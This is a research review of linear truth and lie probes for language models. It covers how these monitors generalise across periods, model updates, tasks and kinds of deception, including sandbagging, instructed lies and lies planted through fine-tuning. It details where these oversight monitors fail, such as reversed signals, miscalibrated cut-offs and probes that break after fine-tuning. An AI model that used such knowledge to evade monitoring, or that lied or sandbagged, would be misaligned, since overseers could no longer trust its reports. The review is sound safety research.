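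A word-count classifier in *SoK* (2024) had an AUROC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, and its most useful words were mostly years. It also reached 0.94 and 0.97 on two collections of books. A high score was therefore no evidence of detecting membership, although these figures don't prove that the published methods relied on dates. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) went further and concluded that such methods only distinguish the concepts of different periods. A later version, WikiMIA-24, moved the date boundary but kept the procedure, so *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) expects it to have the same fault.

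### Leaving out a century

Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a grouped split by period. They had trained probes on the activation at the last token of a historical figure's name to predict the year that person died. Such a probe might only detect the person's century and assign everyone in that century the same year. If the model represents time as a continuous quantity, a probe should also work for a century absent from its training data. They therefore held out one century at a time, and did the same with decades for songs, films and books, years for headlines, and regions for places.

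They measured *proximity error*. For each held-out item, this is the share of other items whose predictions fall closer to that item's true date or location than its own prediction does. Random predictions would give 0.5. The table shows the average errors for Llama-2-70B.

| Items | Block left out | Error with the block in training | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
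| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |
| Places in the world | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |

Leaving a period out of the training data made little difference to the error, while leaving out a country more than doubled it. The probes tended to place a missing country or state in the right direction from the others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the models represent space and time as such. They note that the models could instead have a hierarchy of yes-or-no features whose boundaries don't follow countries or decades.

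The results for time are encouraging, but they average over all the blocks. Most centuries have neighbours on both sides, so a probe trained on deaths in the 15th and 17th centuries only has to interpolate to date one in the 16th. A monitor has a harder task because the conversations it checks come after all of its training data. Only the last block in each set resembles that situation.

### Facts that change after the cut-off

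Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania until January 2023, when Josh Shapiro took over. The sentence "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" was therefore true in 2022 and is false now, but it still produces the same activations in any model that hasn't been retrained.

Questions from a different period can lower a probe's score even when the probe isn't at fault. Suppose a researcher labelled 200 statements about office-holders in 2022, half of them true, and a probe matches all the labels. By 2026, 30 of the 100 offices in the true statements have changed hands. If she corrects the labels, the probe's accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. Rewriting those 30 statements to name the new office-holders wouldn't help if the model's training data ended in 2022, because the data wouldn't include the new appointments.

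Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tried to detect such outdated facts directly. They wrote 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026. They then trained a probe on each of six models to detect *drift*, meaning that the answer had changed since the model's cut-off. For example, Llama-2-7B, which has a cut-off of September 2022, answered "Wolf" when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. The probes used the activation at the start of the model's answer. All questions about the same fact went into either the training set or the held-out set, never both.

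The best probes had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98, but part of this came from the year in the question. An answer can only have changed since the cut-off if the question is about a later date, so a question about 2014 is never a positive item. When Elbadry and colleagues restricted training and testing to years after each model's cut-off, the AUROCs fell by 0.07 on average, to between 0.83 and 0.95. Testing on held-out facts had not removed the cue, because the same years appeared in the training and test sets.

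Removing the earlier years also changed which layer looked best on five of the six models. On Gemma-2-9B, the best layer moved from 10 to 33. Elbadry and colleagues treat 0.07 as an upper limit on the cue's contribution. Some of the cue may remain, though, since an office is more likely to have a new holder four years after a cut-off than one year after.

They then gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed after one model's cut-off but before the other's. In each of the 12 pairs, the model with the earlier cut-off had the higher drift score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. Since the questions were identical, their wording can't explain the gap. Each model has its own probe, so a difference in scale between probes could account for part of it. But within each model, scores were negative for facts that had changed well before the cut-off and rose above zero only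 near it.

Probes for correct answers did not detect drift. Azaria and Mitchell's method, CCS and two measures of the model's uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57. A model recalls an outdated fact in much the same way as a current one, so a truth probe could give a high score to an answer that was right at the training cut-off but is wrong today.

No published study appears to keep the concept, template, generator and model the same and change only the period of the questions. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predict the date itself, and Elbadry and colleagues' clearest test changes the model but uses the same questions. The evidence on how much accuracy a truth or lie probe loses on newer questions is therefore indirect.

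### Using an old probe on an updated model

A probe receives only a model's activations, so the guarantee for held-out accuracy is about those activations. If a developer changes the model, the same questions produce different activations, and the old score no longer applies.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how model updates affect probes for four concepts: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between requests that are unsafe and those that only look unsafe. Duan trained the probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes on the same held-out items. The updates were mainly quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves resources by training only a small set of additional weights. QLoRA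 applies LoRA to a quantized model.

Each of the 2,520 comparisons used one combination of model, probe, update and layer, and one of five random training samples. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Comparisons | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all types | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
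| LoRA merged into the model's weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appeared in both models. The exact percentages are less certain than you would expect from 720 LoRA comparisons, which are far from independent because they come from two models, four question sets and three fine-tuned versions of each model.

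Averaged over all the updates, 57% of the comparisons for personal information were big drops, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for unsafe-looking requests. Some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may explain why that probe did worst. But fine-tuning on refusals barely affected the probe for unsafe-looking requests, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always degrade the related probe.

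A small drop in AUROC could also hide a serious loss in detection. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive items caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

The information was usually still in the activations. In a sample of 42 comparisons, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The researcher runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

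Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard. But on average, the repaired probes for harmful requests and personal information did about as well as the originals. The method requires keeping the old model, and Duan tested only two fairly small models.

These results are less encouraging than those of *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, in which probes for harmful requests ranked requests about as well on two later models as on the earlier one. How an update affects a probe evidently depends on the training involved. An update can also change which concepts share a direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in base models, probes transferred better between ordinary false statements and flattering agreement with a user's mistakes than they did in the chat versions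 developed from those models.

### A model that speaks as a scholar of 1500

A prompt can also change the period a model answers from without changing the model or the statements. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, told models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. Depending on the model, they then affirmed 41% to 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probe readings for these statements also moved towards "true".

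Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations to test whether the models' answers depended on them. The persona's effect shrank by only 0–13%. For example, if the persona had raised the share of falsehoods affirmed from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would bring it to about 57%. A truth probe at the position of the answer correlated strongly with the model's answer (0.82 to 0.94) but accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. Results were similar when the models generated full sentences and when Ghosh used LoRA.

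The probes' readings therefore tracked the answers but did little to produce them. However, the intervention removed only linear directions, and Bürger and colleagues found that a probe could still separate true from false city statements after they removed two such directions. The answers might therefore depend on information about truth that Ghosh's probes missed. Ghosh's study is a single-author forum post, and Ghosh is fairly confident about the persona's effect but less certain about the mechanism. The study also doesn't test whether a probe works on older or newer questions.

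Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) came to a different conclusion about probe readings in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They used 15 personas, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B, and compared falsehoods each person would have believed with falsehoods on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a luminiferous aether transmits light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning made the models assert the period's false beliefs, but barely moved the probe readings for those beliefs towards the readings for true statements. When a user questioned the aether claim, the fine-tuned "Darwin" largely withdrew it.

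Under nearly every persona, Sturgeon and colleagues' probes also scored the falsehoods the person would have believed higher than the matched ones. The two studies disagree about how far the scores moved, and the choice of layer could affect that. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain statements, and on Llama it carried over to chat prompts only in the deeper layers.

Association could also produce such a shift. A prompt about a scholar of 1500 makes the beliefs of 1500 more likely to appear in the following text, so a probe that partly responds to association would move towards "true" even if the model still represented those beliefs as false. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood. But they also found that a probe trained to separate the two kinds of falsehood pointed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the truth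 probe was not simply detecting what the persona would say.

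## Does a truth probe work on new subjects and tasks?

Testing a truth probe on a new template or a newer question changes its task only slightly. Training it on statements about cities and then using it on film reviews, arithmetic or science exams is a bigger change. Some researchers found that truth probes carry over to such tasks fairly well, while others found that the directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular.

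In some of these studies, the label is whether a statement or answer supplied by the researchers is true. In others, it is whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. Most of the favourable results are for supplied statements and answers.

### Eighteen datasets and one model

*How well do truth probes generalise*, a 2024 report, trained a linear probe for every combination of 18 datasets, eight fitting methods and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. That made about 1,440 probes, each trained on 400 questions. The datasets included film reviews, news topics, science questions, and Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities. They supplied both right and wrong answers, for example that a review is positive, and the probe had to tell them apart.

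Some datasets are harder than others, so the report compares each probe with the best one trained on the dataset in question:

recovered accuracy = accuracy of the probe from another dataset / accuracy of the best probe trained on this dataset

A probe's recovered accuracy on a dataset is its accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset, capped at 100%. For example, if the best probe trained on a dataset gets 95% right and a probe trained elsewhere gets 76%, the second probe's recovered accuracy is 80%. In layer 13 and later, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best one, a difference-of-means probe trained on questions about which category a text belongs to, recovered 92.8% on average.

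These percentages overstate how well the probes work, because guessing doesn't score zero. With two choices and a best accuracy of 95%, guessing recovers 53% of the best accuracy. The probe with 76% accuracy keeps only 26 of the 45 points above guessing, or 58%. If the best accuracy were 62%, guessing would recover 81% of it. A reader raised a similar worry, and the author replied that the best accuracies had "seemed sensible" but did not list them.

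Two other choices favoured the probes. For most datasets, a probe counted as correct if it scored the true answer above the false ones for the same question. A monitor usually scores one answer at a time and needs a cut-off, which may be wrong for a new dataset even if the probe ranks answers well. The probe that scored 92.8% was also the best of about 1,440, chosen on validation items from the same 18 datasets, so it would probably do somewhat worse on a nineteenth dataset.

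The datasets came from three earlier papers, and probes transferred well between datasets from the same paper. Each paper had its own prompt style, so some of the transfer may depend on layout. A less convincing explanation is that the probes only detect how likely a statement is. The author tested them on TruthfulQA, where many wrong answers are popular misconceptions, and concluded that 94.6% of the probes with more than 80% recovered accuracy detected more than likelihood.

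Wording alone doesn't explain the transfer between Marks and Tegmark's datasets either. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), classifiers that used only short word sequences scored well below 50% when trained on one of these datasets and tested on another, while Marks and Tegmark's probes did substantially better. But this evidence comes from Llama 2 models from 2023, and the 36% applies to only one of them.

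### Would more varied training data help?

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared training a probe on one dataset with training it on many. They collected 49 datasets from 17 tasks and reserved three of the tasks, comprising eight datasets, for testing. The test tasks were answering questions, summarizing articles and completing sentences. The table shows accuracy on LLaMA2-7b-chat, where guessing would score 50%.

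| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Held-out TruthfulQA | 82% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | The eight test datasets | 54% | 51% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | The eight test datasets | 69% | 70% |
| All 49 datasets | Held-out items from the eight test datasets | 79% | 72% |

The probe trained on TruthfulQA scored fairly well on held-out questions but was little better than guessing elsewhere. Training on 41 datasets recovered much of the lost accuracy, even though none came from the test tasks. The difference-of-means probe also did better than asking the model whether each answer was correct, which was 65% accurate. The probe's accuracy was 77% on Mistral-7B, but on the 13-billion-parameter Llama it beat asking the model by only about one point.

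Variety mattered more than volume. Ten examples from each dataset, 410 in all, gave about the same accuracy as 800 from each. A researcher who can afford to label 400 items would therefore do better to spread them over many tasks. (Liu and colleagues also used 100 validation items per dataset to choose which parts of the model to probe, so their method needed more labels than this suggests.)

For many of the datasets that had only correct answers, GPT-4 wrote the false ones, so a probe could transfer by detecting GPT-4's style. That might have helped on those datasets, but it can't account for all of the transfer. The three sentence-completion datasets come with their own wrong endings, and the difference-of-means probe still averaged 68% on them.

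### Grammar as a comparison

Like truth, grammaticality covers many different cases. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested whether difference-of-means probes for one kind of grammatical error would detect others. They used 25 models and a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump."

Probes were more accurate when the training and test sentences involved the same grammatical phenomenon. The advantage averaged 14.0 percentage points when Li and Kim took activations at the word where the error became clear, and 6.6 points at the final punctuation mark. Just before the error, when the sentence could still have turned out grammatical, the probes showed essentially no ability to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

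Li and Kim also checked whether the probes were detecting improbable sentences. They selected training data in which the ungrammatical sentences were more probable than the grammatical ones, so a probe that relied on probability would have learned the wrong rule. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

This is good evidence that one direction can cover many kinds of grammatical error, though rather weakly. Li and Kim counted a probe as successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five points. In the five strongest models, successful English probes averaged only about 67%. Transfer may also be easier for grammar than for truth, because a grammatical error is visible in the sentence, while recognizing a false statement about Tripoli requires knowing facts about Tripoli.

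### Nearly perpendicular directions

In the main unfavourable study, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three models answer questions from seven datasets and used a language model to judge whether each answer was correct. They then trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset to predict these judgements from the activation at the end of the answer.

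Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions worked on each other's data. Probes for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. To explain this, Azizian and colleagues measured the angle between the probes' weight vectors, using the cosine

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine between two probes' vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal. That is a loose use of the term, since a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better, but the cosine explained only 35% of the variance in how much AUROC the probes lost.

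They then tested whether the directions from six tasks could be combined to recover the seventh. The combined probe has the weights

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

where θ₁ to θ₆ are the finished probes for the other six tasks. Azizian and colleagues used labelled answers from the seventh task to choose the six multipliers and the cut-off, but the probe could not use any direction outside those six. Even with this help, it did worse than a probe trained freely on the seventh task. They concluded that the missing direction lies outside the space that the other six span.

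This conclusion is compatible with a shared truth direction. Suppose each task's probe is the sum of a shared part t, with length 1, and a task-specific part, with length √3, all perpendicular to each other. Every probe then has length 2, and any two have a cosine of 1/4. A single probe's cosine with t is 0.5. Averaging six probes partly cancels the task-specific parts and raises the cosine with t to 0.82, so the shared direction is easy to recover even though the probes are nearly perpendicular. But the average lacks the part specific to a seventh task, so it would do worse on that task than the task's own probe whenever that part helps.

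Another of their results suggests that the tasks are less separate than the title implies. One linear probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven specialized probes, so a single direction can work fairly well for all the tasks if each is in the training data. Probes trained on six tasks were substantially less accurate on the seventh, but six training tasks may be too few, since Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on new tasks kept improving as they added training tasks, up to 14.

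### Does a low cosine rule out transfer?

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared the directions that separate right from wrong answers on different question sets. They gave five small models questions, each with one of its multiple-choice answers, and computed each direction by averaging the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers over 50 questions. To answer a new question, they chose the option that scored highest along the direction. No two of the directions for ARC-Challenge (science exams), high-school biology and TruthfulQA had a cosine similarity above 0.31 in any model.

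For three of the models, the ARC direction was also used on other tasks. The table shows how many percentage points it added on TruthfulQA, compared with choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability.

| Model | Cosine of the ARC and TruthfulQA directions | Gain from the ARC direction | Gain from TruthfulQA's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.30 | 12.9 | 38.1 |
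| Llama-3.2-1B | Within 0.09 of zero | 8.6 | 44.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | −0.02 | 4.8 | 41.5 |

So a low cosine doesn't rule out transfer, but the transfer here is modest. The ARC direction produced 12% to 34% of the gain from TruthfulQA's own direction. The comparison is also easy, because TruthfulQA's misconceptions are often the most probable answers, and any score that depended less on probability might do better. The 4.8 points for Qwen could be due to chance, since Armstrong and colleagues put the threshold for statistical significance in their main results at about 8 points.

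In the same Qwen model, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine between -0.16 and 0.16, yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology questions by 20.4 points, while the biology direction didn't raise it at all. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the biology direction was a noisy estimate because each subject had only 10 to 30 training questions. Two directions can therefore have a low cosine because one was estimated poorly, even when a single direction would work for both tasks.

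The ARC direction did not transfer to HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a plausible continuation of a text. It lowered accuracy by 11.0 to 26.7 points. A plausible continuation is not the same as a true statement, so the failure may reflect the limits of the concept more than those of the probe.

The fitting method can also produce a low cosine, because the noise that logistic regression cancels differs between datasets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares logistic regression weights with a direction nearly identical to the difference of means, using the same training data for both. The median cosine was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another. Azizian and colleagues would call these directions near-orthogonal, although both came from the same task and labels. Retraining the logistic probes on overlapping parts of the data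 gave cosines of about 0.8, so random variation between samples mattered less.

Perpendicular directions can carry the same information. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on several kinds of true and false statements together, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another. They repeated this until they had five perpendicular directions. Each classified every kind of statement well. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a set about insider trading.

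Ying and colleagues propose a similarity measure that replaces u·v with uᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure gives little weight to dimensions in which the activations hardly vary, since those dimensions have little effect on a probe's classifications. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

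The 98% is less surprising given that the new measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items. If the probe trained on the test subject is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must be fairly accurate too. Calculating the measure also requires labels to train a probe on the new subject, and a researcher who has those labels could use them to test the old probe directly.

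A probe can work well on a new task even if a probe trained on that task doesn't work well in the other direction. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), probes predicted whether a model would judge its own answer to be correct. A probe trained on a logical-inference task had an AUROC of 0.93 on trivia questions, but a probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of only 0.59 on logical inference. The ordinary cosine between the two probes was 0.13. Neither this nor any other symmetric measure of angle can explain the difference, because it has the same value in both directions.

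A high cosine does not guarantee transfer either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a task. In one Llama model, 4,616 pairs of these vectors had cosines above 0.80 but transferred with less than 40% accuracy. Function vectors are not probes, but this result is another reason to measure transfer directly.

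### True statements and correct answers

The difference between the two labels could explain part of the disagreement. A model usually has the information needed to contradict a false statement typed by a researcher, such as "Tripoli is a city in Peru," but it often lacks that information when it gives a wrong answer of its own. A probe for the model's own mistakes may therefore have to rely on signs of uncertainty or difficulty, which could vary between tasks. A trivia question might be hard because it mentions an obscure person, and a mathematics problem because it takes many steps. This would fit Azizian and colleagues' finding that general-knowledge probes transferred to other general-knowledge tasks but not to mathematics.

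The 18-dataset report, Liu and colleagues' study and Armstrong and colleagues' multiple-choice tests all use supplied text, as do the statements about facts, logic and fiction in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Armstrong and colleagues also tried their ARC direction on answers generated by a model. The model wrote five answers to each trivia question, and they used the direction to pick one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's first choice and 46.7% for a perfect selector. They attribute the failure to format, since the generated answers were longer and more varied than exam options. But the label also changed, so the test doesn't show whether format was the cause.

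The label can't explain everything, because Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe also failed on supplied answers. Results also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports results for correctness probes moved between three question sets without retraining. On a Llama model, the probes' average advantage over always choosing the more common label fell only from 18.9 to 15.2 points after transfer. On Qwen and Gemma models, the transferred probes did worse on average than that rule.

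The choice of layer may also matter. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple facts had near-perfect held-out scores from layer 4 onwards, but their performance on other tasks varied by layer. Azizian and colleagues used the last layer and one three quarters of the way through the model. Ying and colleagues used layer 33 of 80, which they chose for its performance across subjects. Probes in late layers, where activations mostly represent the next token, may depend more on the kind of answer a task requires.

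Weak transfer also makes a monitor's cut-off unreliable. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and wanted them to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on a seventh. With the default cut-off, the probes accepted 34% on average, but 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter method, designed for several tasks, lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the correct answers, down from 52%.

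## Does a lie detector work on new kinds of lie?

A statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false, so a lie detector must do more than recognise false statements. A language model can lie by stating a falsehood that its instructions require, agreeing with a user's mistake, denying that it knows something it knows, or doing badly on a test on purpose (*sandbagging*). Developers mostly want to catch lies that a model tells for reasons of its own, but they have hardly any real examples of those. They therefore train detectors on lies that are easy to produce and hope that the detectors recognise the rest.

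Changing only the subject of the lies is an easy test. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes trained on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject, such as geography, had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about two other subjects, whichever subject was used for training. But all the lies shared one template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

### From role-play to sandbagging

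A forum study from August 2026 varied the kind of lie by using three datasets from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In the first, a model plays characters who have a reason to lie. In the second, it may conceal insider trading, and in the third, it may deliberately choose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The study trained a separate logistic regression probe on each dataset in each of five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

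On held-out dialogues from the training dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. The 30 tests on a different dataset averaged 0.468, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Five of those tests, which applied probes trained on role-play to sandbagging, had AUROCs of only 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 averaged about 0.52.

The probe's AUROC of 0.157 on the sandbagging set shows that its scores are strongly related to the label, but in the wrong direction. With 420 deceptive and 512 honest replies, chance would typically move an uninformative probe's AUROC only about 0.019 away from 0.5, and 0.157 is 18 times as far away. Multiplying every score by −1 would raise the AUROC to 0.843.

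Flipping the probe's sign isn't a practical fix, because a researcher needs labelled examples of sandbagging to discover that the sign is wrong, and the flipped probe would then misclassify role-play. A monitor with a reversed signal is worse than no monitor, since it flags honest replies and doesn't flag lies.

A reversed cue could produce such scores, for example if lying characters write longer replies than honest ones but sandbagging models write shorter explanations. The forum study did not identify the cause. The role-play dialogues are free conversation and the sandbagging items are multiple-choice, so the difference in format may contribute. Probes trained on sandbagging also scored 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging items, even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that something simple separates the two classes.

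The five reversals are not independent, because all the models processed the same replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The small models were reading another model's lies rather than telling their own. The layer may matter too. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained a role-play probe on Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on Apollo's sandbagging set. Their probe used layer 15 and had an AUROC of 0.606, compared with 0.157 for the forum study's probe, which used a layer just over a quarter of the way through the model, or about layer 9.

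Choosing a better layer doesn't always help, though. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes in a 27-billion-parameter model had an average AUROC of 0.602 on kinds of deception they weren't trained on when each used the best layer for its own training data. Retraining them at the best layer for the test data gave 0.574. On MASK, an honesty benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, probes trained on instructed lies had AUROCs between 0.147 and 0.753, depending on the model. Detection wasn't easier in larger models. A role-play probe's AUROC on MASK was 0.854 in a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.222 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

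### Training on one kind of lie or on half of them

Kretschmar and colleagues' *Liars' Bench* (2025) made broader comparisons possible by collecting honest and dishonest replies from several open models. It includes both lies induced by a prompt and lies that models learned to tell through fine-tuning. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, that Kretschmar and colleagues found two established types of detector performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

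Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used *Liars' Bench* to train probes on one kind of lie and test them on three others. The training data came from conversations in which a user asks whether one of Azaria and Mitchell's statements is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probes were small neural networks that combined a reply's text, the probabilities the model gave its words, and activations from up to six layers. The other kinds of lie were:

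- the convincing game, in which a model describes itself as the opposite of what it normally claims to be;
- the harm-pressure knowledge report, in which a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing an answer that it knows;
- harm-pressure choice, in which the user again states a harmful purpose and the model picks a different multiple-choice answer from its usual one.

With 3,000 training conversations and all six layers, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on the other kinds. On harm-pressure choice, it was 0.49 for a Llama model and 0.47 for a Mistral model. The researchers grouped the split by statement, so near copies can't explain the 0.99. But the split didn't show how narrow the probes were, because the model had been told to tell every held-out lie.

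Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly detected the system prompt's instruction to lie. The probes never received the text of the system prompt, but activations over the reply can contain information from everything before it. On Llama, AUROC fell least (by 0.18) on the convincing game, whose system prompts can also tell the model to lie.

More training data made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie. AUROC on these lies stayed level up to about 560 conversations and then fell, while AUROC on held-out instructed lies kept rising. The overall drop was small, averaging between 0.015 and 0.028 depending on how many layers the probe could use, and some combinations of model and lie improved. But a researcher who used the held-out score to decide how much data to collect would have continued past the point where the probes did best on new kinds of lie.

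Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) started with more varied lies in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings, including sandbagging at chess, agreeing with users' errors and giving false reasons for an answer. Instead of probes, they used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about transcripts of the models' own replies.

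Training on half the lie types raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Neither further training nor combining datasets closed the gap, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Liu and colleagues found that truth probes improved on new tasks as they added training tasks, so variety evidently doesn't help every detector. Hopkins and colleagues used 12 settings, fewer than the 28 families of transcripts in *Telling FIBS*, and their result doesn't rule out a benefit from much broader data.

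Some detectors did transfer. One was trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't handle a kind of text art, and it worked well on sandbagging at chess, where the model also pretends to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Superficial similarity between two settings predicted transfer better than Hopkins and colleagues' categories of lie did.

These figures don't apply directly to probes, and Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on a model's internal representations might do better. But they found a gap similar to the one Goyal and colleagues found, which suggests that simple classifiers are not the only reason for poor transfer.

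### Lies that a model learned in training

When a prompt leads a model to lie, a detector can use the prompt as a cue. But the lies that worry developers most might come from a goal that the model acquired in training, and nothing in the conversation would reveal it. Cooney and colleagues therefore made 13 *model organisms*, models trained to have a particular fault so that researchers can study it. One believes that its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says no.

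They compared these models with ordinary models that lied about trivia in response to various prompts. Two of the detectors were probes. Apollo Research's probe learns to distinguish a model's activations on factual sentences after an honest instruction from its activations on the same sentences after a deceptive one. The "Did you lie?" probe uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to that question. A third detector uses only the probabilities of a model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives medians.

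| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Duan found that fine-tuning can ruin an existing probe by changing the activations. That can't be the explanation here, because Cooney and colleagues trained new detectors for each model organism.

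Much of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from the cut-off. Apollo's probe still ranked trained lies above honest replies 75% of the time, but its cut-off, set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, was too high for those lies. A detector that flags 1% of honest replies and 5% of lies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52. Apollo had earlier reported that its probe caught 96% of role-play lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the cut-off incorrectly. It used scores for single tokens, although the probe scores a reply by averaging across its tokens. With the correct cut-off, the probe caught 73.2%. This mistake doesn't affect the AUROCs of 0.96 or more that Apollo also reported.

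The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When a prompt alone made an ordinary model hide its belief about the user's gender, Apollo's probe was already near chance, but the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The later failure of the "Did you lie?" probe therefore appears to come from the fine-tuning rather than from the kind of lie.

Prompted lies became easier to detect as models became more capable. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. This differs from the trend in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, but that trend came from far fewer models. Cooney and colleagues did not measure whether trained lies also become easier to detect in larger models, because all their model organisms have 27 billion parameters.

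### Are the labelled lies really lies?

A lie detector can appear to fail because the test statements are wrongly labeled as lies. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model fine-tuned to deny something might have come to believe the denial, or might produce it automatically.

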